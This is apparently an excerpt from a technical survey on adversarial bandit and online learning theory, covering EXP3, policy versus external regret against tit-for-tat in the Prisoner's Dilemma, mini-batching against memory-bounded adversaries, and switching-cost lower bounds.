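EXP3's guarantee still holds against adaptive adversaries, because the proof only needs each loss estimate to be correct on average given the past, however the adversary used it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* likewise extends a lemma by Russo and colleagues from oblivious to adaptive adversaries by conditioning each expectation on the history. But EXP3's guarantee is for pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the action that has the lowest loss averaged over all possible runs, while realised regret uses the best action within each run.

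Against a fixed list of losses, the same action is best in every run, so pseudo-regret equals expected realised regret. Against an adaptive adversary, the two can differ greatly. Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B in each of 1,000 rounds. The adversary assigns zero loss to both actions in round 1. In every later round, it assigns a loss of 1 to the action the learner did not play in round 1 and 0 to the other.

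- The learner loses 499.5 on average.
- Action A loses 0 in half of the runs and 999 in the other half, which also averages 499.5. The same is true of B, so the pseudo-regret is 0.
- In every run one of the two actions lost nothing, so the expected realised regret is 499.5.

Choosing actions by coin toss is a poor strategy, and EXP3 would soon learn which action incurs no loss. Still, *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) cautions that a bound on pseudo-regret does not by itself bound realised regret against an adaptive adversary. This matters when two bandit algorithms play each other in a zero-sum game, since each is then an adaptive adversary to the other. *Efficient Online-Bandit Strategies for Minimax Learning Problems* (2021) points out that the usual proof that their average play approaches a solution of the game requires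 a bound on expected regret, and that a bound on pseudo-regret is not enough.

EXP3.P, a variant of EXP3, closes the gap. The trouble with EXP3 is that its estimates for rarely played actions vary so widely. EXP3.P works with rewards instead of losses. It reserves some probability for trying all actions equally, and it adds a bonus to every estimated reward, with a larger bonus for actions it rarely takes. The bonus biases the estimates upwards, which makes it unlikely that the algorithm underrates a good action for long. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) restates the resulting theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the realised regret is at most

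$$\sqrt{\frac{TK}{\ln K}}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+5.15\sqrt{TK\ln K}.$$

For two actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 13,900, or 0.014 per round. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi derive a bound on expected realised regret by integrating such a bound over δ, which replaces ln(1/δ) with its average value of 1 and gives about 7,760. EXP3's bound on pseudo-regret, a weaker guarantee, is 1,665 for the same game. The bound on expected realised regret is therefore between four and five times as large, but both grow at the same rate in T.

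### An adversary that copies EXP3

Neither guarantee protects EXP3 from linear policy regret. In the 2012 paper that contains Theorem 1, Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that repeats EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability with which EXP3 is about to play it. They state the outcome without proof, but deriving it takes only a few steps.

If EXP3 plays action j with probability $p_j$, its expected loss in that round is $\sum_j p_j\cdot p_j$. This sum is at least 1/k, with equality when all k probabilities are equal, so EXP3's expected loss over T rounds is at least T/k.

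The probabilities also stay close to equal. When EXP3 plays action j, it observes a loss of $p_j$ and divides it by $p_j$, so its loss estimate for the chosen action is always 1. Each play therefore multiplies that action's weight by $e^{-\eta}$. An action that has been played more often than the others becomes less likely, so the distribution drifts back towards uniform.

Now suppose that the learner had played A from the start. The adversary still runs its copy of EXP3 and enters A as the action played in every round. Each entry lowers the weight of A by the factor $e^{-\eta}$ and leaves the other weights alone, so after t rounds the copy gives A a probability of

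$$\frac{e^{-\eta t}}{e^{-\eta t}+k-1}.$$

That probability is also the loss of A, and it shrinks exponentially. The total over all rounds is at most about $1/((k-1)\eta)$. Since η is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a fixed number of actions, the constant action loses only an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$. For two actions, with $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln K/(TK)}$:

| | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| EXP3's expected loss | at least 500 | at least 500,000 |
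| Loss of playing A throughout | 26.6 | 833 |
| Policy regret | at least 473 | at least 499,167 |
| External regret (bound) | 53 | 1,665 |

Randomness does not protect EXP3 from this adversary, because the adversary does not need to predict which action will be drawn. It raises an action's loss in proportion to how much EXP3 relies on that action, and EXP3 never plays one action long enough to observe that the loss would fall. Unlike the adversary of Theorem 1, this one harms only some learners. For example, a learner that picks an action at random and keeps it has no policy regret here.

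### When delayed losses arrive mixed together

External regret can also become linear when the adversary neither predicts nor sees the current draw, if the feedback is poor enough. In advertising, for example, today's clicks may come from several earlier advertisements, and the site records only the total. In the theoretical version, called composite anonymous delayed feedback, the adversary splits each loss into parts that arrive over the next few rounds, and the learner observes only the sum of the parts that arrive in each round.

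Wan, Sun and Zhang (2022), in *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback*, proved that reactive losses make external regret linear in this setting, even if the adversary remembers only one past action. In their construction, the learner has two actions, and the adversary secretly picks one, Z, by a coin toss. In odd rounds, Z has loss 0 and the other action has loss 1, but the loss arrives one round late. In even rounds, both actions have loss 1 if the learner played Z in the previous round and 0 otherwise, and this loss arrives immediately.

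| Learner's action in the odd round | Loss, odd round | Loss, even round | Observed, odd round | Observed, even round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The other action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Whatever the learner does, it observes losses 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., and it never finds out which action is Z. Averaged over the coin toss, it picks the wrong action in half of the T/2 odd rounds. External regret holds the even-round losses fixed, so the comparator Z incurs 1 less loss for each wrong pick, and the pseudo-regret is at least T/4.

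But every way of playing, including playing Z throughout, gives a total loss of exactly 1 per pair of rounds, so the policy regret is zero.

Delay alone increases regret much less. According to *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2021), regret is of order $\sqrt{(d+1)KT}$ for delays of up to d rounds if the adversary fixes in advance both the losses and how they are split across rounds. If the losses are fixed and only the splitting reacts to the learner, Wan and colleagues show that the best possible rate is $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the losses react as well, external regret becomes linear.

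### When adaptive adversaries are no harder than oblivious ones

How much an adversary gains by reacting depends on the problem. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that chooses the order in which it classifies n items, and the paper's bound on the number of mistakes improves only by a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$ when the adversary is oblivious. Reacting can matter more in the related problem of estimating a probability distribution from a sample that contains planted data. There, *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) constructs a class of distributions that is learnable if the adversary plants its data without seeing the sample, but not if it sees the sample first.

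*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) determines when an adversary can force linear regret in yes-or-no classification. In each round, the adversary picks a distribution from a permitted collection, and a question is drawn from it at random. The learner answers 0 or 1 and then sees the correct label. The comparator is the best rule in a fixed class, such as the thresholds, which answer 1 up to some cut-off and 0 beyond it.

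If the collection contains every distribution, even thresholds are impossible to learn. The adversary asks about the midpoint of the interval in which the cut-off can still lie, labels it by a coin toss, and repeats this in the half that fits the label. Any learner is wrong half the time on average, yet some cut-off fits all the labels. An oblivious adversary can do the same by tossing all the coins beforehand.

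Blanchard and Kpotufe proved that for thresholds, and for linear classifiers, which divide a space along a flat boundary, sublinear regret is possible against adaptive adversaries exactly when it is possible against oblivious ones. This holds for every collection of permitted distributions, although the rates may differ. For thresholds, the condition for sublinear regret is that there is a single reference distribution where any interval with very little probability also has little probability under every permitted distribution. This stops the adversary from concentrating on ever smaller intervals.

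Other classes of rules do separate the two adversaries. One example uses an infinitely deep tree in which every node has one child for each number between 0 and 1. Each rule assigns 1 to the nodes on the path from the root to some node, and 0 to all others. In each round the adversary picks a node, and the question is one of that node's children, drawn at random.

An adaptive adversary labels the randomly drawn child by a coin toss. If the label is 1, it names that child next, and if the label is 0, it names the same node again. The learner is wrong half of the time, while one path fits every label. An oblivious adversary has to name all its nodes in advance, and the probability that a randomly drawn child lies on the way to one of them is zero. No path then contains more than one of the drawn children, so a learner that always answers 0 has a regret of at most 1. The adaptive adversary's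 advantage here comes entirely from seeing which children were drawn earlier, and it doesn't need to see the learner's answers.

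## When external regret and policy regret disagree

The website that kept its old layout had no external regret but linear policy regret. A learner can also have no policy regret but linear external regret. Both cases occur in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where every way of playing against a certain simple opponent has linear regret of at least one kind. Anyone designing a learner for such an opponent has to decide which kind of regret matters more.

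### Tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect can cooperate with the other by keeping silent, or defect by giving evidence. Poland and Hutter use these rewards for the learner, and the opponent's rewards mirror them:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns the learner 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. The learner earns 3 less when the opponent defects than when the opponent cooperates, regardless of the learner's own action. Defecting is therefore better in a single round, but each player earns only 1 if both defect and 3 if both cooperate.

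Suppose the game lasts T ≥ 2 rounds and the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in round 1 and then copying the learner's previous action. This opponent is an adaptive adversary with memory 1. We use rewards instead of losses, so regret is the comparator's total reward minus the learner's.

A learner that always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or T + 3 in total. Cooperating throughout would have earned 3T, so the policy regret is 2T − 3. External regret holds the opponent's moves fixed at one cooperation followed by T − 1 defections. Cooperating against those moves earns only 3 in total, so the learner has no external regret.

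A learner that always cooperates meets an opponent that cooperates T times. Defecting against those fixed moves would earn 4T.

| Learner's play | Learner's total | Cooperating, opponent's moves fixed | Defecting, opponent's moves fixed | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3T | 3T | 4T | T | 0 |
| Always defect | T + 3 | 3 | T + 3 | 0 | 2T − 3 |

No strategy could earn 4T against tit-for-tat. A defection before the last round gains 1 and then loses 3 in the next round, so the best possible total is 3T + 1, earned by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. The learner that always cooperates earns only 1 point less, but its external regret is linear.

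A no-regret learner ends up with the worse outcome in this table. With full information, exponential weights shifts towards defection because, given the opponent's move, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating in every round. With T = 1,000 and the usual step size for rewards rescaled to [0, 1], it cooperates about 37 times on average, mostly early on, and earns about 1,080 points out of a possible 3,001. De Farias and Megiddo used this example to argue against regret minimisation in repeated games. They wrote that a player who followed such an algorithm would regret it very much on learning later that the opponent had been playing tit-for-tat.

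### Why both regrets cannot be small

Mixing the two actions doesn't resolve the conflict. Suppose the learner defects in d of the T rounds. Its external regret is T − d, because each cooperation gave up 1 point against the opponent's fixed moves. Its policy regret is at least 2d − 3, because each defection gains 1 and each defection before the last round costs 3. Therefore

$$\text{external regret}+\tfrac12\,\text{policy regret}\ \ge\ T-\tfrac32.$$

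If either regret is sublinear, the other must be linear. The inequality also holds for the expected regrets of a learner that randomises.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved that such conflicts exist with a different game, in which the reward depends on the current action and the two before it. The actions are 0 and 1. If the learner's last two actions were both 1, playing 1 again earns 1/2 and playing 0 earns 1. Otherwise, both actions earn 0. Switching to 0 after two 1s therefore earns an extra 1/2 in that round, but the learner must then play two more 1s before it can earn anything again.

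Their theorem follows from counting rounds.

1. Let N be the number of rounds that come directly after two 1s, and let z be the number of those rounds in which the learner plays 0. The learner earns 1/2 in N − z rounds and 1 in z rounds, or (N + z)/2 in total.
2. With the past held fixed, always playing 0 would earn 1 in each of the N rounds. The external regret is therefore at least N − (N + z)/2 = (N − z)/2.
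3. Playing 1 from the start earns 1/2 in every round after the second, or (T − 2)/2. The policy regret is therefore at least (T − 2 − N − z)/2.
4. Each of the z departures makes the next two rounds worthless. Allowing for the first two rounds of the game and for a departure at the very end, this gives N + 2z ≤ T.
5. Add the bound in step 2 to three times the bound in step 3, and use step 4. The result is

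$$\text{external regret}+3\times\text{policy regret}\ \ge\ \frac{T}{2}-3.$$

For T = 1,000 the right-hand side is 497. A learner with a policy regret of 20 therefore has an external regret of at least 437, and one with an external regret of 20 has a policy regret of at least 159. Three simple ways of playing show the trade-off, with small constants left out:

| Learner's play | Reward per round | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
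|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, ... | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, repeated | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 0, 0, 0, ... | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

(This game comes from the paper's appendix. The main text sketches a symmetric version that also rewards departing from two 0s, but that version doesn't prove the theorem, because repeating 1, 1, 0, 0 earns 1/2 a round on average and has neither kind of linear regret. The appendix in turn claims that a learner with sublinear external regret must have sublinear total reward, which the middle row contradicts. The theorem itself is correct.)

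### The case for policy regret

Those who prefer policy regret first object that external regret makes an impossible comparison. In the Dilemma, the comparator earns 4T by defecting in every round while its opponent responds to a history of cooperation. Arora, Dekel and Tewari see no reason for anyone to use this quantity as a baseline. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) calls the comparator's value "hardly interpretable" when the adversary adapts, and *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* calls policy regret the natural benchmark for strategic opponents.

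A second objection is that a learner can lower its external regret without improving its own results. Arora, Dekel and Tewari imagine an action that always causes the adversary to give every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that repeats this action loses 1 in nearly every round, but so does every comparator, so the external regret stays below a constant. They write that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Similarly, constant defection in the Dilemma keeps tit-for-tat defecting, which cuts the total credited to cooperation from 3T to 3.

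Apart from Theorem 1, policy regret has its own weaknesses. Its usual comparators are constant actions, which can perform poorly. Suppose the opponent in the Dilemma retaliates only after two defections in a row. A learner that always cooperates then earns 3 a round and has no policy regret, although alternating between defection and cooperation would earn 3.5.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the learner with whole strategies, which are rules that choose each action based on everything that has happened so far. In its measure, Repeated Policy Regret, the opponents keep their own strategies and respond to the comparator's moves. When two tit-for-tat players meet, each has linear external regret. But neither could have gained more than 1 point over the whole game by switching to any other strategy, so Repeated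 Policy Regret is sublinear.

The stronger comparators make the benchmark harder to attain. Liu and colleagues prove that sublinear regret is impossible in general unless the comparator's strategy changes slowly over time and both the comparator and the opponents have imperfect memories. The guarantees for their three algorithms require further conditions and do not cover an opponent that plays exact tit-for-tat, because its probability of cooperating jumps between 0 and 1. A version of tit-for-tat that makes occasional random mistakes satisfies some of these conditions. But one algorithm, which minimises a simplified form of the regret, requires that the opponent's probability of cooperating in a two-player, two-action game vary by at most 1/15 with the history, so the opponent can hardly react to past play. These results do more to support the new benchmark as a description of good play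 than to show how to achieve it against tit-for-tat.

### The case for external regret

EXP3 keeps external regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary, but Theorem 1 rules out any such guarantee for policy regret. Poland and Hutter stress that bounds like EXP3's need no assumption about how the data arise. For someone who knows nothing about the environment, a guarantee on external regret may be more useful than a better guarantee that no algorithm can give.

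The guarantee also limits how badly a learner can do. De Farias and Megiddo note that, in the long run, regret-minimising algorithms achieve at least the maximin value of a repeated game, which is the largest average reward a player can secure whatever the opponent does. In the Dilemma this value is 1, because defecting earns at least 1 against any move. An opponent therefore cannot hold a no-regret learner's average reward below 1 for long, though the learner may miss the gains from cooperation. To get those gains, it has to test whether the opponent will cooperate in return, and it loses 1 point on each test if the opponent always defects.

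External regret is also easier to check. With full information, the record of a game contains every loss needed to compute it. Policy regret depends on how the adversary would have responded to histories that never happened, so computing it requires a model of the adversary or an assumption about it, such as short memory.

External regret is still a poor measure of success against tit-for-tat, where low external regret guarantees only a third of what steady cooperation earns. But the conflict may be rarer in practice than the theorem suggests. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that self-interested opponents need not behave like the adversary in their proof. They also show that low external regret brings low policy regret when both players use no-regret algorithms whose probabilities change slowly. That result doesn't cover tit-for-tat, because one defection completely reverses its next move.

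### Comparing with an expert in the learner's situation

Poland and Hutter proposed a third benchmark, which compares the learner with an expert "put in our situation". They explain it in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (2005) with a "heaven-hell" example. One expert always prays and the other always curses. A learner that only prays stays in heaven and loses nothing, but a single curse sends it to hell, where it loses 1 in every later round. The benchmark evaluates experts on the game actually played, so once the learner has cursed, the praying expert is in hell too and loses as much as the learner.

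If the expert takes over for only one round at a time, this benchmark is the same as external regret, and it favours defection against tit-for-tat. Poland and Hutter solve this by letting the chosen expert play for a block of rounds. Two rounds are enough in the Dilemma:

| Learner's action before the block | Two rounds of cooperation earn | Two rounds of defection earn |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
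| Defected | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Cooperation wins by 1 point from either starting position. Other opponents may take longer to respond, and the learner doesn't know how long, so the blocks grow without limit. The proof requires them to grow slowly. In the version of the algorithm for a finite list of equally weighted experts, the first 255 blocks last one round each, two-round blocks begin at the 256th, and three-round blocks begin at the 6,561st.

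The resulting guarantee holds against any adaptive adversary. With n experts and T rounds, the learner's average loss exceeds that of the best expert, judged on the actual game, by at most a constant times $n^2T^{-1/10}$. This expression shrinks very slowly as T grows. For two experts and a million rounds it is still about 1, the largest loss possible in a round, so the bound is useful then only if the constant is small. Poland and Hutter say that their bounds seem irrelevant in practice except for small classes of experts.

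De Farias and Megiddo had earlier used growing blocks with a related benchmark. Each time their algorithm selects an expert, it follows that expert for one round more than the last time and records what the expert earns. In the long run, the algorithm's average reward is at least as high as the average that any expert actually earned while being followed. This again needs no assumption about the opponent, but the guarantee is weak if the learner's earlier moves have already reduced what the experts can earn. In their Matching Pennies game, for example, a learner that missed the secret string satisfies the guarantee while winning nothing on average, because every expert it then follows also breaks even. The opponent is "flexible" if an expert's average reward over a long stretch approaches the same value whatever happened before. Against such an opponent, an expert's record matches what it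 would have earned if the learner had followed it alone.

### After an irreversible first step

A modified version of the game in Theorem 1 shows how the benchmarks account for a mistake that a learner can't undo. The game has 1,001 rounds, and neither action incurs a loss in the first. If the learner opens with A, then in every later round A incurs a loss of 1 and B a loss of 0.6. If it opens with B, the later losses are 0.4 for A and 0 for B. Two learners open with A. One switches to B in round 2, and the other never switches.

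| Learner's play | Total loss | External regret | Regret against an expert who takes over in round 2 | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A once, then B | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| A throughout | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 1,000 |

Policy regret is linear for both learners, even though the first made no mistakes after an uninformed opening choice. It compares each learner with the best action it could have committed to before the game began. Someone who will restart the same system, or who is choosing between systems before launch, needs that comparison because the opening choice did lose the 600 points.

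The other two benchmarks measure only what the learner could still change after the opening. They agree here because actions after round 1 have no lasting effect, but they disagree against tit-for-tat. External regret measures how much better another fixed action would have done against the opponent's actual moves, while Poland and Hutter's benchmark measures how much better the learner would do over the next block of rounds by handing control to an expert now. The latter suits a learner whose opponent will respond to the learner's next actions.

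However, the answer depends on the length of the block. In Poland and Hutter's example, a learner that is in hell at round t returns to heaven if it prays for t rounds in a row. Their algorithm almost surely ends up staying in hell. Its blocks are far shorter than t, and within such a block the praying expert loses as much as the cursing one, so the learner appears to have no regret. Policy regret is linear here, but it would be just as large if hell had no exit, so it can't distinguish a learner that missed an exit from one that had none. An expert that took over at round t and prayed for 10t rounds would reveal the difference, because its average loss would be only 0.1 if there were an exit. But to run that test, the learner would have to commit to more rounds than it has already played, the same requirement that prevented learning in Ryabko and Hutter's example of slow recovery.

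## Limits on memory that make learning possible again

The adversary of Theorem 1 has to remember the learner's first action for the whole game. An adversary with memory m can't do this, because once the learner has repeated an action for m rounds, the adversary remembers nothing else. By repeating an action a little longer than that, the learner can find out how well the action would do if played permanently. Arora and colleagues turned this idea into a general method called mini-batching, which makes policy regret sublinear against every memory-bounded adversary. The adversary's losses may still change from round to round in any way.

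### How mini-batching works

Mini-batching is a wrapper around a base learner, which can be any learner with sublinear external regret against adaptive adversaries.

1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ (tau) rounds, with τ larger than m.
2. At the start of a block, ask the base learner for an action and play it throughout the block.
3. At the end of the block, give the base learner a single number, the average loss over the block. Then return to step 2.

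The base learner so plays a shorter game of J = T/τ rounds (rounded down). In the example of the website with two layouts, the learner moves towards layout A without blocks, but week-long blocks lead it to layout B.

Let R(J) be the base learner's bound on external regret over J rounds. We bound the policy regret by comparing the wrapped learner with any constant action y.

1. In the shorter game, the base learner's external regret is at most R(J), measured in block averages. Each block has τ rounds, so the regret in actual losses is at most τR(J).
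2. The comparator for external regret plays y within a block, but the adversary still reacts to what the learner did in earlier blocks. This can affect only the first m rounds of the block. In each of them, the comparator loses at most 1 more than if it had played y from the start of the game, which adds up to at most Jm over all blocks.
3. From round m + 1 of the block, the adversary remembers only y. The comparator's loss is then exactly what it would have been if it had always played y.
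4. At most τ rounds are left over after the last full block.

Together these steps give

$$\text{policy regret}\ \le\ \tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

Longer blocks increase the first term because the base learner gets feedback less often. They reduce the second because fewer rounds follow a change of action. For EXP3, $R(J) = C\sqrt J$ for a constant C, so the first term is $C\sqrt{T\tau}$. With τ of order $T^{1/3}$, both terms are of order $T^{2/3}$. Balancing the two terms in the same way for a base learner with external regret of order $J^q$ gives policy regret of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$.

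With two actions, memory 1 and a million rounds, the EXP3 bound that Arora and colleagues use, $\sqrt{7JK\ln K}$, comes to about $3.1\sqrt J$. This bound is looser than the one given earlier. Their formula for the block length, $\tau=(7K\ln K)^{-1/3}T^{1/3}$, gives 47 rounds.

| Block length τ | Base learner's regret | Cost of the old history | Total bound | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,851 | 100,000 | 109,861 | 0.110 |
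| 47 | 21,356 | 21,277 | 42,680 | 0.043 |
| 74 | 26,797 | 13,514 | 40,385 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 98,509 | 1,000 | 100,509 | 0.101 |

Blocks of 74 rounds minimise the bound, but blocks of 47 are nearly as good. The guarantee is useful only in a long game. For T = 1,000 and blocks of five rounds, the bound is 425, or 0.43 per round.

Arora and colleagues also allow a comparator that changes its action up to s times, provided the base learner has a guarantee against such comparators. Each change affects at most one block, so it adds at most the block length, τ, to the bound. With blocks of 47 rounds, 100 changes add at most 4,700.

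### Longer memories

The learner can run the method without knowing m, since the formula for τ doesn't contain it. For any fixed m, the blocks eventually become longer than m as T grows. But in a game of a given length, not knowing m can leave the learner without a useful guarantee. With blocks of 47 rounds, the bound exceeds one million, the largest possible loss, once m reaches 46, and the theorem no longer applies when m is 47 or more.

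A learner that knows m can lengthen its blocks to suit. The best length is proportional to $m^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, and the policy regret then grows with $m^{1/3}$ instead of m. The bounds per round for a million rounds and two actions are:

| Memory m | Blocks of 47 rounds | Blocks chosen for m | Length of those blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 74 |
| 10 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 345 |
| 40 | 0.872 | 0.139 | 870 |
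| 100 | no guarantee | 0.189 | 1,603 |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | 0.411 | 7,442 |
| 10,000 | no guarantee | 0.903 | 34,543 |

A learner that knows m can also leave the first m rounds of each block out of the average, so that the average it reports depends only on the current action. The base learner then needs a guarantee only against oblivious adversaries, which more algorithms have.

No method, including the longer blocks, can guarantee sublinear policy regret when m is a sizeable fraction of T. Suppose the adversary divides the game into stretches of m + 1 rounds and lets the learner's action in the first round of each stretch determine the losses of every action in the other m. Only about T/m of the learner's choices then matter, and each affects m rounds. An ordinary bandit problem with T/m rounds can force regret of order $\sqrt{T/m}$, so this adversary can force policy regret of order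 $m\sqrt{T/m}=\sqrt{mT}$, which is linear in T if m grows in proportion to T.

### Opponents that forget in other ways

Making a learner change its action less often is an older idea. According to Arora and colleagues, Merhav and colleagues (2002) had already obtained policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ against memory-bounded adversaries with an algorithm for the full-information setting. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe that work as using a more informative kind of feedback, which they call counterfactual, where the learner sees the whole function $f_t$ after each round, including the losses it would have had if it had chosen different actions in earlier rounds.

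The Strategic Experts Algorithm of de Farias and Megiddo is the method with growing blocks described in the previous section. It works in phases.

1. In phase i, choose an expert at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise choose the expert with the highest average reward so far.
2. Follow that expert for N rounds, where N is the number of phases in which the algorithm has chosen it, including this one.
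3. Update the expert's average reward over all the rounds in which the algorithm followed it, and start the next phase.

The algorithm does as well as the best expert in the long run if the opponent is flexible. An opponent is flexible if each expert has a value μ such that, after any history, the expert's average reward over the next s rounds differs from μ by at most $c/s^{\alpha}$ in expectation, for some constants c and α > 1/4. Tit-for-tat satisfies this condition if the experts are constant cooperation and constant defection. Cooperation earns 3 in every round except perhaps the first, when it may earn 0, so its average is within 3/s of 3. Defection earns 1 in every round except perhaps the first, when it may earn 4, so its average is within 3/s of 1. In an expert's tenth phase, which lasts ten rounds, cooperation averages at least 2.7 and defection at most 1.3. The opponent in the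 opening-string example isn't flexible, because it never forgets the first s rounds.

The algorithm explores very little, making only about 14 random choices on average in its first million phases. In a follow-up paper, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, de Farias and Megiddo calculated that the number of phases needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of experts. The growth is only polynomial if the algorithm explores in phase $i$ with a probability such as $1/\sqrt i$.

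The follow-up also states that an opponent with bounded memory is flexible. This is true for experts that repeat one action against an opponent with a fixed response rule, but not in general. A memory-bounded adversary in Arora and colleagues' sense may raise and lower all losses over longer and longer stretches, so that no expert's average converges. An expert's own strategy can also make early actions have a lasting effect. If the expert plays tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat, the two cooperate forever if both cooperated in the previous round, defect forever if both defected, and otherwise take turns defecting. The expert's average reward is then 3, 1 or 2, respectively, although the opponent remembers only one action. Conversely, a flexible opponent can have unlimited memory if it gives old actions less and less weight.

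Ryabko and Hutter allow much slower forgetting. They call an environment *value-stable* if the reward lost in recovering from k bad actions grows more slowly than k, which is the condition given earlier. Their agent works through a numbered list of candidate environments. It acts on the first candidate that fits its experience and regularly tests another that would give a higher reward. Eventually its experience rules out one of the two. If the environments are only recoverable, so that recovery may take too long, another of their agents still comes close to the best average reward infinitely often, but it may fall well below that average in between.

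| Condition | What a bad past can cost | What must stay stable | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory m | At most m | Nothing, losses may change in any way | Policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ for fixed m |
| Flexible opponent | At most $c\,s^{1-\alpha}$ over the next s rounds | Each expert's average reward | Best expert's average reward in the long run |
| Value-stable environment | An amount that grows more slowly than the number of bad actions | The best average reward | Best average reward in the long run, for a numbered list of environments |

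Bounded memory is the strictest condition on forgetting, but it gives a rate and allows arbitrary changes in the losses. Ryabko and Hutter's conditions cover many more kinds of reaction, but their guarantee has no rate, and Arora and colleagues point out that the algorithm is computationally intractable. Poland and Hutter's growing blocks fall in between. They work if the best expert can bring the environment into an optimal state within a fixed number of rounds, as constant cooperation does with tit-for-tat. A different choice of parameters improves their rate from $T^{-1/10}$ to nearly $T^{-1/3}$, the rate of mini-batching, but makes the bound depend more on the number of experts.

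### Why bandit learners cannot beat the two-thirds rate

Arora and colleagues didn't know whether a better algorithm could improve on $T^{2/3}$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that with bandit feedback none can, even if the adversary reacts only by charging a switching cost of 1 whenever the learner changes its action. (They allowed losses to drift outside the usual range.)

Let the loss of action A follow a random walk that adds an independent random step with standard deviation 1 in each round. The loss of action B is the same walk shifted up or down by $T^{-1/3}$, and a coin toss before the game decides the direction. In a game of a million rounds, the shift is 0.01.

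A learner that stays with one action sees only a random walk, which looks the same whether that action is the better one or not. When it switches, the observed loss changes by a random step plus or minus 0.01. To tell a shift of 0.01 from noise of size 1, the learner needs about $(1/0.01)^2$ = 10,000 switches, and the penalties for them add up to 10,000. If it switches much less often, it can do little better than guess. A wrong guess adds 0.01 to its regret in each of a million rounds, and a guess is wrong half the time, so guessing adds 5,000 on average. Both amounts are of order $T^{2/3}$. The exact theorem guarantees regret of at least $T^{2/3}/40$, which is 250 here.

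After a million rounds, the walk is typically about 1,000 away from where it started, so the losses don't stay between 0 and 1. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) solved this with a "multi-scale" random walk. Each round has a parent, found by writing the round's number in binary and changing the last 1 to 0. The loss in a round is the parent's value plus a new random step. Round 7 (111 in binary) has parent 6 (110), whose parent is 4 (100), whose parent is the starting point 0. The value in round 7 is therefore the sum of three steps, instead of the seven in an ordinary walk.

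In a million rounds, no value is the sum of more than 20 steps, so small steps keep the losses between 0 and 1 with high probability. The walk also limits what a switch can reveal, because a switch is informative only through later rounds whose parent came before it, and there are never more than 20 of these. If every round had the starting point as its parent, the losses would be independent, and a learner could compare the actions by playing each in one long stretch, with a single switch.

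The resulting lower bound is $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/(100\log_2 T)$. For two actions and a million rounds, it is only about 6, while the best mini-batching upper bound is about 40,000. The theorems settle how regret grows, up to logarithmic factors, but leave its size in a given game very uncertain. Dekel and colleagues also showed that low regret forces frequent switching when switches are free. A bandit learner that guarantees regret of order $T^{\alpha}$ can be made to switch about $T^{2(1-\alpha)}$ times. For EXP3, where $\alpha = 1/2$, this is of order $T$, up to logarithmic factors.

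*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) removed the remaining logarithmic gap for oblivious losses with switching costs. Up to constant factors, the best possible regret is $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ divided by the two-thirds power of $\ln(2+T/K)$, or T if that is smaller. Simple mini-batching is therefore slightly suboptimal. It gives every round in a block the same weight, although the rounds just before and after a switch are the most informative about the difference between two actions. In the random walk, for example, neighbouring rounds are separated by one random step and distant rounds by many. Gan's learner switches at a random time within each block and compares the average losses over 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds on either side. The rounds closest to the switch enter every comparison, so they count most. The learner also briefly plays another action at times, with higher probability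 after a high loss, which cancels an error that playing in blocks would introduce. With two actions and a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 5.6, though the constants could outweigh it. The result doesn't cover memory-bounded adversaries in general, which can respond to a switch in ways other than adding a switching cost.

### When full information helps

With full information, switching costs alone don't force regret of order $T^{2/3}$. In the random-walk game, the learner sees both losses, so it knows after the first round which action is better. In general, the algorithm "follow the lazy leader" keeps both its regret and its expected number of switches to order $\sqrt T$. It works much like the one-draw version of follow the perturbed leader, which is safe here because the losses don't react to the learner. With two actions, such a learner switches only when the gap between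 their total losses crosses a secret number. That number is spread over a range of order $\sqrt T$, and the gap moves by at most 1 per round. The probability of a switch in any round is therefore of order $1/\sqrt T$, and the expected number of switches over the game is of order $\sqrt T$.

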